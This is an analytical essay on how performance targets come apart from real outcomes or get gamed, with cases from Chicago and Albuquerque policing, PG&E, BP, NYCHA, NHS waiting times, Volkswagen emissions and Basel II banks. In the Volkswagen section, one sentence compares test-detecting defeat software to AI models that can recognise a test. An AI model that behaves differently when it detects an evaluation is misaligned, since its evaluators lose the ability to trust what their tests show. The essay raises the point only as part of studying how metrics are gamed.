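An institution judged on its success rate may instead be tempted to raise it by attempting less. Chicago may be an example. Its police reported a success rate of over 90% in home searches after the number of searches had fallen from nearly 1,400 a year to 230.

Suppose a police department has 1,400 possible home searches in a year. In 230 of them the evidence is very good, and officers would find contraband 92% of the time. In the other 1,170 they would find it half the time. If the department does all 1,400, it finds contraband in about 800, a rate of 57%. If it does only the 230, its rate rises to 92%, but it finds contraband in only about 210. The rate excludes the 1,170 searches it skipped, even though half of them would have found contraband.

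That example is invented, and the actual figures don't show that Chicago did this. Charles gives no success rate for 2019, so the rate may not have risen. When Judge Pallmeyer questioned the drop in searches, Larry Snelling, the superintendent at the time, agreed that it had a drawback. He said that searches would increase once officers had finished their new training, which covers the use of force, children's exposure to trauma and the accuracy of sworn statements. He didn't claim that the department had been choosing only its surest cases.

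The rate also doesn't show whether a department is searching too many homes or too few. If the department searched 600 homes next year and found contraband in 450 of them, that would be more than twice as many as in 2025, but its success rate would have fallen to 75%. To judge whether this was an improvement, someone would need to know how many searches officers made, what they found, and how many people they searched for no reason.

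### A target tied to risk rank

The California regulator, the CPUC, kept the mileage count and added a condition about where the miles had to be. In an early version of its resolution, it wanted a senior officer to verify that PG&E was sending crews to the highest-risk lines first. In the version it adopted, it asked for "a substantial majority" of the work to be on the highest-risk zones. It also required a report every 90 days describing the risk model, listing the projects and explaining any planned work that did not put the riskiest lines first.

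PG&E's new goal was to do more than 80% of its work in the riskiest 20% of "circuit protection zones", which are segments of line between two protective devices. It also kept its target of 1,800 miles. By the end of June 2021 it had completed 595.5 miles, according to PG&E (2021), and it finished the year with 1,983. Of those 1,983 miles, 98% were in the riskiest 20% of zones, and 96% were in the riskiest 10%.

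That 98% is not comparable with the 4.9% from the year before, because the older figure covers 20 circuits out of several hundred, while the newer one covers a fifth of all zones, under a new model. PG&E gave the court a better comparison. It had removed 167,765 higher-risk trees in 2020, and in November 2021 it expected to remove 252,542 that year over roughly the same number of miles. That would be an increase of about half, which a count of miles would not show. PG&E also installed sturdier equipment on fewer miles of line in 2021 than it had planned, but calculated that the 180 miles it chose would reduce risk by 58% more than the original plan. These are the company's own figures, one of them a forecast, and it presented them to a judge who had criticised it for years. But they move in the direction that Baker's model predicts when a measure matches its purpose more closely.

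On 1 December 2022 the commission ended the enhanced oversight, announcing in a press release that PG&E had completed the required corrective actions (CPUC, 2022). The commission had good evidence that the crews had moved, but less evidence about the danger itself. Its safety staff noted that PG&E had not compared the model's estimates of risk before and after the 2021 work, and consultants PG&E had hired to review the model made a similar observation. Counts of actual fires don't provide the missing evidence. By mid-July 2021 PG&E's equipment had caused about 40% more reportable ignitions than by the same point in 2020, but this was during an extreme drought and before crews had done most of the year's clearing.

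A target like this can only be as good as the list it uses. If the regulator had imposed the same rule in 2020, PG&E could have met it with either the September list or the January one, but its crews would have gone to largely different places depending on the list. An officer could have truthfully signed the verification in either case. Even the improved list omitted a zone in the riskiest tenth because of a naming error, which PG&E found and corrected later in 2021.

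The new ranking offered some protection against the old problem of easy miles. PG&E used laser scans and inspection data to count the trees in each zone and adjusted the zone's score for their density, so treeless stretches were less likely to reach the top. A committee led by the company's chief risk officer had to approve changes to the work plan, with representatives of the federal monitor and the governor's office attending. Within a zone, though, every mile still counted the same, so a crew could leave the hardest stretch until last.

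PG&E could not learn from a ranking of its lines whether clearing trees was the best way to protect them. In July 2021 it began adjusting equipment on some lines to cut the power faster when something touched them. It reported about 80% fewer ignitions on those lines than the average for the previous three years, but the change also made outages more frequent and longer. According to internal documents described by The Hill, PG&E later judged the enhanced tree programme inadequate, after spending more than $2 billion on it, and decided to change its strategy.

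## Figures that measure paperwork or a different hazard

The police department in Albuquerque, New Mexico, reached full compliance with its federal consent decree in May 2024. From 2022 to 2025 its officers shot at people about 15 times a year, up from about nine times a year from 2014 to 2021. Unlike PG&E's crews, who had gone to the wrong places, Albuquerque's police did most of what the decree required. It is harder to establish how much those tasks had to do with shootings.

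The Justice Department began investigating the police department in 2012. In March 2014 officers killed James Boyd, a homeless man with schizophrenia. The next month the investigators reported an "overwhelming pattern of unconstitutional use of deadly force", as Joshua Bowling recounts for Searchlight New Mexico, a nonprofit newsroom. The city then agreed to nearly 300 reforms.

### Rising scores and rising shootings

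The monitor, James Ginger, graded each reform on policy, training and daily practice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *U.S. v. City of Albuquerque* says the department had finished most of the easier policies and training programmes by May 2017. Practice took much longer. Ginger's report on March to July 2023 gave the department 100% for policy, 99% for training and 94% for practice, as the city announced in *APD in compliance with nearly all of DOJ Settlement Agreement*. His next report found full compliance, according to Stone (2024) in *Albuquerque Police Department officially met reform requirement*. But at a court hearing that June, Justice Department officials put compliance at 96%. Heild, in *DOJ, experts praise Albuquerque PD’s compliance with use of force reforms*, attributes the remaining 4% to the civilian agency that investigates complaints against officers, which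 was understaffed and slow.

| Period | Shootings | Per year | Progress of the decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | 9 | City agrees to the reforms |
| 2015–2018 | 34 | 8.5 | Most policies and training programmes ready by May 2017 |
| 2019–2021 | 27 | 9 | Monitor still finds misconduct investigations deficient in 2021 |
| 2022 | 18 | 18 | Justice Department lets the city monitor much of its own progress |
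| 2023 | 14 | 14 | Policy 100%, training 99%, practice 94% |
| 2024 | 13 | 13 | Full compliance |
| 2025 | 15 | 15 | Judge ends the decree in May |

Bowling gives nine shootings for 2014 and 13 for 2023, but the Albuquerque Police Department's *2024 Annual Use of Force Report* (2025) describes 2024's 13 shootings as 7% fewer than the year before, which implies 14 in 2023. KOB's *APD stats show increase in shootings with police* reported 54 shootings from 2018 until late 2022, including 17 in 2022. Subtracting those 17 and the ten the department logged in 2018 leaves 27 for 2019 to 2021.

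News reports often describe the 13 shootings of 2024 as 13 people shot, but the department counts incidents. In those 13 incidents, officers fired towards 19 people, three of them bystanders.

Ginger's own reports would have been a poor guide to any of this. Searchlight New Mexico's *Basic math errors, faulty statistics, conclusions that don’t add up* found a table in one of them that listed 77 police shootings for 2015 to 2017, when police records showed 24. A later report reused the same table for 2018 alone. The city says it regularly wrote to point out misrepresentations in the reports. Still, such a large error in a case about deadly force suggests that the people following the decree were paying more attention to the compliance scores than to the shooting figures.

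### What chance could explain

Bowling compared nine shootings in 2014 with 13 in 2023, an increase of 44%. Those two years alone prove very little. If the true rate hadn't changed, each of the 22 shootings was equally likely to happen in either year, and the probability that 13 or more would fall in the later one is

$$P(X \ge 13) = \frac{1}{2^{22}}\sum_{k=13}^{22}\binom{22}{k} \approx 0.26$$

Using the department's count of 14 for 2023 lowers the probability to 20%. Either way, luck alone could easily have produced the increase.

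Counts vary widely from year to year even in much larger cities. Los Angeles police shot at people 47 times in 2025 and 19 times in 2026 up to late November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD shot at more people last year than any other major U.S* (2026).

A longer record gives a clearer picture in Albuquerque, where officers were involved in 70 shootings in the eight years to 2021 and 60 in the next four. At a constant rate, about 43 of those 130 would have fallen in the last four years, and the chance of 60 or more is well under 1%. This calculation is slightly unfair to the department, since the second period was chosen to start in 2022 because that was a record year. But even without 2022, the chance of 42 or more shootings in the following three years is only about 1%. Both results assume that one shooting doesn't make another more likely. The rise was probably real, but these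 calculations don't show what caused it.

### Which danger the decree was for

At the June 2024 hearing, Judge James Browning said people had asked him how the police department could be complying with the decree when shootings were as frequent as at the start. Paul Killebrew, of the Justice Department's civil rights division, called the number of shootings "deeply troubling" and said the Justice Department had not anticipated it. But he said the original finding concerned unlawful shootings for which officers faced little accountability. His staff had examined the incidents of 2022 and 2023 and how the police evaluated them, and did not see that pattern continuing.

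If the underlying risk is unconstitutional force, a count of all shootings is too broad and could rise while that risk fell. Most people in Albuquerque probably cared about a different risk, a resident's chance of being killed by an officer, so the decree promised them less than they may have assumed.

Killebrew's answer also depends on how well anyone can tell a lawful shooting from an unlawful one. In November 2022, officers shot Jesus Crosby 11 times while he was in a mental health crisis and holding nail clippers. KOB's *APD celebrates progress amid concerns over police shootings* reported that the department's force review board initially decided the killing had broken no police rules, which appalled a federal official. In 2026 the city paid Crosby's family $6.5 million and admitted that the incident "should have been handled differently", according to Reisen's *N.M. city to pay $6.5M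 in fatal shooting of man*. The case suggests that the number of shootings found within policy partly reflects who reviews them, though one bad decision doesn't discredit every other review.

The department's main reply is that officers meet more armed and dangerous people than they used to. A lawyer for the city told Browning that every suspect officers shot at in 2023 was armed, all but one with a gun. A police spokesman told City Desk ABQ that 12 of the 15 people in 2025 had guns, and the others had a replica gun, a knife and a hammer.

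Those figures matter for judging the individual shootings, but they don't show that armed encounters have become more common. The Journal's *Albuquerque marks record number of police shootings in 2022* reported that 85% of the cases reviewed since 2018 involved a gun or something that looked like one. The share in 2025 was 87%. Testing the department's explanation would require a count of all the armed people officers met, including those they arrested without firing. In Los Angeles, the police chief suggested the same explanation for the rise in 2025, but his department's own report found that attacks on officers had fallen slightly, from 738 to 710.

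Albuquerque's police have better evidence in their arrest figures. They booked 9,907 people into jail in 2022 and 14,148 in 2024, and shootings per 10,000 arrests roughly halved, from 18 to nine. Whether this means safety improved depends on whom they arrested, because a department could get the same result by arresting thousands more people for trivial offences. The spokesman said officers had made more felony arrests in recent years, which would make the comparison more favourable to the police.

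The two sides also count mental health crises differently. The city's lawyer said no shooting in 2023 began as a behavioural health call. In the report that found full compliance, Ginger was highly concerned about "the sheer number" of shootings of people in crisis or with mental illness. Both could be right, since a dispatcher may record a call as a crime in progress when the person committing the crime is also in crisis.

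### Force short of shooting

Total force fits the compliance scores much better, at least for a while. The department recorded 952 force interactions (each is one person subjected to force at one place and time) in 2020 and 549 in 2023, a fall of 42%, while the monitor's assessments of its practice improved. This fall is the strongest evidence that the decree changed policing, and it benefited residents if officers recorded force as fully in 2023 as in 2020.

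In 2024, the year of full compliance, the number rose by 35% to 739. A 16% increase in arrests accounts for about half of the rise. The most serious category of force, which includes shootings, police dog bites and injuries that put someone in hospital, grew from roughly 88 interactions to 140, even though the department had moved some force against handcuffed people out of that category during the year. Killebrew had told the court in June that serious incidents "continue to decline", which was no longer true by the end of the year.

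The Albuquerque Police Department's use-of-force totals since September 2025 are harder to compare with earlier ones, because a "show of force", such as pointing a gun at someone, no longer counts as a use of force (*Monthly Use of Force Report January 2026*, 2026).

### The drunk-driving unit

In January 2024, federal agents served search warrants on three officers from the department's drunk-driving unit, a defence lawyer and the lawyer's paralegal. The Albuquerque Journal's *How the DWI unit probe nearly got derailed* describes the allegation that officers took kickbacks from the lawyer's office in return for not filing charges or not turning up in court. The scheme allegedly lasted more than a decade. The district attorney dismissed nearly 200 cases, and the lawyer's assistant pleaded guilty in January 2025, according to Criminal Legal News, an advocacy publication.

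The decree was mostly about force, but it also covered how the department investigated and disciplined its officers. The monitor had repeatedly criticised those controls. In his report on February to July 2021, he called the department's misconduct investigations deficient. When the department scored 94% for practice in 2023, its three remaining problems all involved investigations into force and misconduct. By May 2024 the monitor was satisfied with the controls. One of his associates, who had followed the disciplinary system since 2015, told the court that he had seen "more than box-checking".

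The monitor's favourable report covered August 2023 to January 2024. During those months a court official complained that an officer had steered an arrested driver to a lawyer who could make the case disappear. The civilian oversight agency sent the complaint to the officer, who was already a suspect in the secret FBI inquiry. He charged the driver two business days after receiving it, almost three months after the arrest. The agency's director said the police union's contract required her to notify him. A police spokesman said a complaint alleging a crime should have gone to the department's internal affairs division instead. Sending it there might not have been much safer, because by early 2024 two members of that division were under investigation in the same case (Kaplan 2024, *APD DWI Unit Investigation*).

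A monitor can read a sample of complaint files and judge whether investigators interviewed the right witnesses and finished on time, but will learn little from them about misconduct that nobody reports. A driver who had paid to avoid a conviction had good reason to keep quiet, so the department could have greatly improved its handling of complaints without discovering the scheme.

Judge Browning asked whether missing such a large problem would affect compliance. Killebrew said it was too early to know whether the system had failed or a few individuals had broken the law, but that a widespread problem would raise "serious questions about the efficacy of reform". The bribery makes a good accountability score weaker evidence that the department can find its own wrongdoing, though it doesn't show that officers were using force unlawfully.

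### The end of the decree

The agreement required two years of sustained compliance before it could end. In April 2025, less than a year after the monitor's finding, the city asked the Justice Department to join it in seeking dismissal, and Browning granted their joint request on 12 May. The City of Albuquerque's *It's Official* (2025) attributed the dismissal to "full and effective compliance" with all the terms. A commentary for New Mexico PBS, *The 11-Year Police Reform Effort in Albuquerque Should Not End*, objected that the city had never completed the two years. Cayton reports that the head of the civil rights division, now under a new administration, said the city's police operated constitutionally.

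Eleven of the 15 shootings in 2025 were fatal, up from eight of 13 the year before. McClelland reported in *Suspect shoots 2 men in front of N.M. officers before fatal OIS* that officers had shot seven people, five of them fatally, by about the end of July 2026. That pace would produce about 12 shootings in the year, fewer than in 2025, but the difference is far too small to show a trend.

Both the police union and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) say that the decree failed to reduce shootings. The union's president told Bowling that the city "did not get what you paid for" after it had spent nearly $40 million. The ACLU, by contrast, wants less reliance on police altogether. Neither has shown what would have happened without the decree, and evidence from a single city isn't enough to establish that.

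### Decrees in other cities

Researchers have tried to answer that question by comparing many departments. In *Police Consent Decrees and Civil Rights Litigation* (2017), Zachary Powell, Michele Meitl and John Worrall examined federal civil rights lawsuits against 23 departments that came under decrees and estimated that filings fell by between 23% and 36%. In *Going Local* (2020), Li Sian Goh studied killings by police and found about 29% fewer where a federal intervention included a consent decree with court-appointed monitoring.

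These results are encouraging, and the outcome Goh measured is close to the harm residents fear most. But the Justice Department tends to investigate a police department after an unusually bad period, when some improvement would probably follow anyway. Publicity about a decree may also encourage people to sue even if officers are behaving better, which makes lawsuits a less reliable measure.

In *Policing the Police* (2020), Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer studied how federal investigations of police departments affected crime. Crime fell after most investigations. But in five cities where the investigation followed a widely publicised incident of police violence, including Chicago and Baltimore, they estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years. They thought the most likely reason was that officers had abruptly cut back on police work. In Chicago, recorded contacts between police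 and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation began. A department that cuts back this way might shoot fewer people because its officers meet fewer, while residents face more danger from each other. The study covers investigations, so it can't show what consent decrees do once they are in place.

Newark, New Jersey, is a more hopeful case. The city entered a decree in 2016, rewrote its main policies and trained its officers in de-escalation. City officials then reported that no officer had fired a shot on duty in 2020. Homicides had roughly halved since 2013, so the police don't seem to have achieved this by letting violence grow. But the city was also funding community groups that intervene in disputes, which may have made officers' work less dangerous.

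One year without a shot is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A department that averages three shootings a year will, by chance, have none in about 5% of years. Minutes into 1 January 2021, a Newark detective shot and killed Carl Dorsey, who was unarmed. If the reporting year had started and ended a day later, it would have included that shooting, even though the policing would have been the same.

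### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack, formed a vapour cloud and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The safety figure BP had been watching mostly measured other kinds of accident.

*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007), by a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker, found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge its process safety, meaning how well it controlled the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Injury rates had improved, and managers had mistakenly taken this as evidence that process safety was acceptable.

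Most recorded injuries at a refinery are things like falls, strains and cuts. Handrails and gloves prevent many of them but don't fix a faulty level gauge or a corroded pipe. An explosion may depend on several such failures happening at once, and they hurt nobody until then.

The usual measure in the United States is the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR, where $N$ is the number of injuries that need more than first aid or meet certain other criteria, and $H$ is the number of hours worked:

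$$\text{TRIR} = \frac{N \times 200{,}000}{H}$$

The injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is a year's work by 100 full-time employees. Suppose that staff at a refinery work four million hours a year and suffer 20 recordable injuries, a rate of 1.0. Managers repair the stairs and enforce the rules on gloves, and the rate falls to 0.5. Meanwhile, they postpone maintenance, and the annual chance of a major explosion rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. In 99 years out of 100, the injury rate would show only the improvement, and a manager could earn a bonus for it without falsifying any figures.

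### How much of an injury rate is luck

Injury rates are often unreliable even as a measure of ordinary injuries. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021), Matthew Hallowell and colleagues analysed 17 years of data covering more than three trillion hours of work, largely in construction-related industries. They attributed 96% to 98% of the variation in recordable injury rates to chance and found no discernible association between those rates and deaths.

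That percentage depends on how many hours go into each rate, because chance affects a rate less when it covers more hours. If injuries occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of separate events. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for three employers, each with a recorded rate of exactly 1.0.

| Hours worked | Injuries | Range of true rates consistent with the record |
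|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 million | 10 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| 20 million | 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The smallest employer could be one of the safest in its industry or one of the most dangerous. A client choosing between contractors with injury rates of 0.9 and 1.1 would be choosing largely by luck unless the contractors were enormous. Even the employer with 100 injuries would have learned about its injury rate, not its chance of an explosion.

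### Pairing work with results

The Baker panel recommended that BP use both leading and lagging indicators for process safety. Leading indicators, such as the share of safety valves with overdue tests, measure whether the protections are working. Lagging indicators, such as the number of unplanned releases of flammable material, measure what has gone wrong.

Comparing compliance figures with outcomes can expose mistakes in either. If the valves pass their tests but releases keep increasing, the tests may be poor or the danger may come from somewhere else. If tests are badly overdue but nothing has leaked, the refinery may have been lucky. In Albuquerque, the 94% practice score and the shootings of 2022 and 2023 should together have prompted someone to ask which reforms were supposed to reduce shootings and whether officers were meeting more armed people. Browning asked something similar,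 but only when the decree was almost ten years old.

The second figure is less useful when the harm is rare. With 13 shootings in one year, the next year's total would have to fall to four before a conventional statistical test, at the 5% level, could distinguish the change from chance. A real reduction of a quarter would be worthwhile but would usually go undetected for years. Pooling several years of data helps, but it delays the result.

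Another option is to count a related event that happens more often. With 739 force interactions in a year, a change of about 10% is large enough to notice, if the incidents are independent. Refineries can similarly count small leaks. This works only if the common event shares its causes with the rare one. BP wrongly assumed this was true of injuries.

In Albuquerque, the number of force interactions fell by 34% between 2020 and 2022, while shootings reached a record high. Over the next two years, force rose by 18% and shootings fell by 28%. A few years of small numbers can't prove that the two are unrelated, but using total force to predict whether shootings would rise or fall would have given the wrong answer in both periods.

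When a harm is too rare for counts to be useful, investigators can learn more by examining each case. They can ask what the officers knew, whether they had time to wait, and which policy or training might have led to a different result. Albuquerque's police found that two of the 13 shootings in 2024 (15%) violated policy, compared with 3.7% of all force cases. Two cases are again too few for a reliable rate, but one involved officers firing at a moving vehicle, a specific problem a supervisor can act on before the next shooting.

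## Improving the number without improving the condition

BP's injury rates were accurate but measured the wrong danger. Even a figure that measures the right danger can improve while the danger stays the same, if people change the records, change the definition or threshold, or behave differently when tested. All three are gaming, though the people doing it may believe they are following the rules.

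### Mould in New York's public housing

In 2012, workers from the New York City Housing Authority (NYCHA) replaced the bathroom walls in Maribel Baez's apartment in the Bronx but did not fix the leak behind them. The mould came back within a month, according to The City (2024), a local news site. Baez, who has asthma, became the lead plaintiff in a class action against NYCHA, the largest public landlord in the United States. NYCHA settled within months, and federal judge William Pauley approved a consent decree in April 2014.

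The decree measured compliance by repair speed, requiring NYCHA to complete 95% of work orders for simple repairs within seven days and 95% of those for complex repairs within 15 days. NYCHA had also agreed to stop the water at its source instead of bleaching or painting over the mould, as the Natural Resources Defense Council, which helped represent the tenants, explained in *COURT* (2015).

NYCHA then changed how it recorded repairs. Assisted Housing Management Insider's *PHA Didn’t Follow Court-Ordered Mold Remediation Timeline* (2016) describes the new system. When a tenant complained, staff opened a "parent" work order and closed it once they had identified the problem. They then opened a "child" order for each skilled trade, and each child order restarted the clock. If a plumber takes 12 days, then a plasterer 14 and then a painter 13, all three meet a 15-day deadline, but the tenant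 waits at least 39 days.

Pairing the parent and child orders raised the average for simple repairs from 6.8 days to 8.7 in the first quarter and from 6.3 to 9.5 in the third. Between those two quarters, the unpaired average improved by half a day, while the paired average got worse by almost a day.

NYCHA argued that the deadlines applied to each task and not to the whole repair. NCLEJ, another of the groups representing the tenants, reports in *Judge to Appoint Special Master to Oversee NYCHA Compliance with Mold Contamination* that Pauley rejected this in December 2015 as a "cramped and superficial interpretation" of the decree. He ruled that the clock started with the tenant's complaint, and appointed a special master, an outside official, to oversee compliance for the court. Landlord v. Tenant's *Court Appoints Special Master to Enforce Mold Remediation* reports that he refused to order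 NYCHA to pay $10,000 for each apartment where mould had returned, because he found no wilful misconduct or bad faith. Opening separate orders for separate trades is an ordinary way to run a maintenance department, but NYCHA used them to measure a deadline meant for the whole job.

The reports were still wrong three years later. In November, Pauley (2018) found in *Baez et al v. New York City Housing Authority* that NYCHA had "consistently misreported" how long complex repairs took. The tenants' data analyst calculated that the quarterly average ranged from 15.1 to 35.5 days between February 2017 and April 2018. Mould came back after 43.6% of repairs in the year to April 2018, and after almost 48% in the last quarter of that period. NYCHA excused this by saying that the decree contained no formal obligation about mould coming back.

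Recurring mould can even help a score based on speed. Let $r$ be the chance that mould returns after a repair, and suppose that each return leads to a new work order. The average number of orders needed for one lasting repair is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.436$, that is about 1.8 orders per bathroom. If a crew painted over each patch of mould within a week, a hundred mouldy bathrooms would produce about 177 orders and the crew would score 100%. If the crew instead took ten days to fix each pipe for good, there would be only 100 orders, but the crew would score 0% because every order would be late.

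The revised decree, which Pauley approved in that opinion, explicitly required NYCHA to prevent mould from returning. It also required "best efforts" on every repair, because under the 95% rule NYCHA could dismiss any tenant's complaint as one of the worst 5%. Independent analysts would check the data and the mould, and an ombudsperson would take up tenants' complaints. The decree would no longer have a fixed expiry date, which had given NYCHA a reason to stall. The deadlines stayed at seven and 15 days, although Pauley had earlier objected to reusing deadlines that NYCHA had failed to meet.

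Even a better measure leaves out homes that the decree doesn't cover. In April 2021, the court ruled in *Baez et al v. New York City Housing Authority* that the revised decree no longer covered everyone in the lawsuit (Pauley, 2021). The dispute concerned tenants in NYCHA housing funded through Section 8, a federal subsidy, and the court adopted a further agreement that December (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2021).

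NYCHA's on-time rate for simple repairs was a poor guide to the state of its buildings. By the end of January 2024, it was completing 97% of simple repairs on time but only 31% of complex ones, The City reported. The backlog of mould and leak requests had grown from 35,000 in late 2019 to nearly 77,000, and the average time to complete a mould order had risen from 38 days to 266.

The 266 days are hard to interpret too. NYCHA used to close orders after quick cosmetic fixes, so the older average was probably too low. Keeping an order open until a plumber has finished makes the records more accurate but raises the average. An average of completed orders also rises when workers finish the oldest jobs. NYCHA officials said that new mould and leak requests had halved and that workers had put 6,200 broken roof fans back into service, both of which suggest real progress. Repairs of all kinds later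 averaged about 470 days, up from 370 in 2024, according to CBS News' *NYCHA takes 470 days on average to make repairs in apartments*. A NYCHA executive blamed the large number of paint orders that staff create under a separate federal agreement. He may be right, but the tenant CBS interviewed was waiting for plasterers and painters.

### Eight minutes and four hours

Between 2001 and 2005 the British government gave every National Health Service (NHS) trust in England, such as a hospital group or an ambulance service, an annual rating of zero to three stars (Bevan and Hood, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, 2006). Trusts with bad ratings were publicly shamed, and their managers could lose their jobs. Waiting times counted heavily toward the rating, and *What's measured is what matters*, a longer paper by Bevan and Hood (2006), examines what happened to them.

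A target dating from 1996 required ambulance crews to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening ("Category A") calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. It became a key target in the star ratings for 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

Some services classed fewer than 10% of their emergency calls as life-threatening (Category A), while others classed more than 50%. They could also start the clock at different moments.

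An ambulance service that reaches 60 of its 100 Category A calls in time scores 60%. If its managers widen the category to include another 100 calls, mostly close to ambulance stations, and crews reach 90 of those in time, the score rises to 150 out of 200, or 75%. The service then meets the target without any patient getting an ambulance sooner. Bevan and Hood don't show that a service did exactly this, but they report that the classification rules sometimes gave patients in urgent need a lower priority than less serious cases in Category A.

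Some hospitals openly changed a definition. Patients admitted as emergencies had to be in a hospital bed within 12 hours, so staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Emergency departments had a separate four-hour target, and some kept patients queueing in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting it. This delayed the start of the measured wait and could leave someone else waiting for one of those ambulances.

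Other people changed the record directly. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Normally, the number of calls falls unevenly but gradually as response times rise from seven minutes to nine. The corrected data had a spike at eight minutes and an abrupt drop after it, which strongly suggests that someone had changed times just over the limit to times just under it.

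Emergency departments had a milder peak at four hours. This is weaker evidence of false records, because a doctor who sees a patient after three hours and 50 minutes because the deadline is close has really shortened the wait. Doctors also reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week when officials measured performance. Patients who came that week may have had excellent care, but the result was a poor guide to care during the rest of the year.

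Some waits did fall, though probably by less than the official figures suggest. Officially, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In patient surveys, the share who said they had been seen within four hours rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96%. Patients may misremember their waits, but there is no obvious reason why they would remember them more favourably two years later, so the eight-point rise is decent evidence of a real improvement.

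Comparing England with the rest of the UK also suggests that the targets helped. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had officially been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. LSE, the university where Bevan works, calls this a "natural experiment" in its summary of his research.

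Trusts reported their own waiting lists, which weakens the evidence. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. If those trusts were typical, deliberate misreporting alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between countries. Bevan and Hood were more cautious, concluding that they could not tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine, partly because nobody had audited the data systematically.

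Even an accurate waiting list would not have shown whether patients were safer. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

### Cars in the laboratory

Regulators traditionally measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, with its driven wheels on rollers. In the European test used until 2017, a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, covering 11 km. Using the same pattern for every car makes the results comparable, but it also means that engineers know every acceleration in the test and have years to prepare for it.

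Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation describing software that did this using the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. A car being tested on rollers accelerates and brakes for many minutes while nobody turns the steering wheel. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

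The laboratory figures were accurate, and an auditor could have confirmed them by repeating the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Gregory Thompson and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. A BMW they tested mostly stayed within the limit, so driving a diesel on ordinary roads didn't by itself explain the high emissions. AI models that can recognise a test raise a similar difficulty.

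Manufacturers could produce most of the difference between laboratory and road results without secret software. To get a low official figure for carbon dioxide, they could fully charge the battery beforehand, choose tyres that rolled easily and run the test at a favourable temperature. The European rules allowed much of this. Engineers could also concentrate on fuel savings that counted in the test, such as switching the engine off when the car stopped, since it was stationary for much of the test.

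In *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), Uwe Tietge and colleagues compared official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records from more than a million European cars. Cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 39% more in 2017. Over that period, the official average for new cars fell from roughly 170 grams per kilometre to 119, a reduction of 30%. Applying the two gaps to these averages gives on-road emissions of about 184 and 165 grams, a reduction of only 10%. About two thirds of the official percentage reduction therefore did not occur on the road.

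Drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical, and more air conditioning or heavier traffic could widen the gap without anyone exploiting the test. But a constant bias can't explain a gap that grows almost fivefold. From 2017 the European Union replaced the old cycle with a more demanding one and introduced road tests for nitrogen oxides. Manufacturers can optimise for the new tests too, but the more closely the tests resemble ordinary driving, the more likely a car built to pass them will also be cleaner on the road.

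### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and they usually prefer to hold less of it. Under older international rules, a loan to a company without a credit rating required capital equal to 8% of the loan, however safe the company was. Newer rules, called Basel II, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting in the next year, and loans with lower estimates required less capital.

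This gave banks a reason to make loans look safe. A bank might hold a €100 million loan with 2.5 years to run, on which it would lose 45% in a default. If the true probability of default is 1%, the Basel formula requires about €7.4 million of capital. If the bank reports 0.5%, it needs only €5.6 million, about a quarter less. Nobody can prove from a single loan that 0.5% was wrong, because a borrower with either probability will most likely repay.

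Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, therefore compared banks' estimates with what happened to many loans, using German records from the years after the new rules arrived in 2007. German banks moved their lending to the new system in stages, so the same bank could have some loans whose capital requirement depended on its estimates and others still under the older rules. A recession would affect both kinds of loan, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the rules from that of the financial crisis.

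In an earlier version of the paper, the default probabilities that banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates, a large error when many of those probabilities are only a percent or two. Loans made under the model-based rules also defaulted more often and lost more than other loans, even though the banks had to hold less capital against them. The understatement was greater at banks that had more to gain from it.

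Banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the model-based rules, which suggests that their lending staff knew these loans were riskier than the figures sent to the regulator implied. This counts against the innocent explanation that the models relied on data from good years and failed in a bad one. But banks did not choose at random which loans to move to those rules first, so some of the difference in default rates may come from differences between borrowers. This is less of a problem when comparing a bank's estimate with the later default rate, since a model is supposed to allow for the kind of borrower.

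Like NYCHA, the banks produced their own measure, but in their case the danger may have grown. A bank that understates its risk, makes riskier loans and holds less capital is more likely to fail than it was under the crude 8% rule.

### Signs a reader can look for

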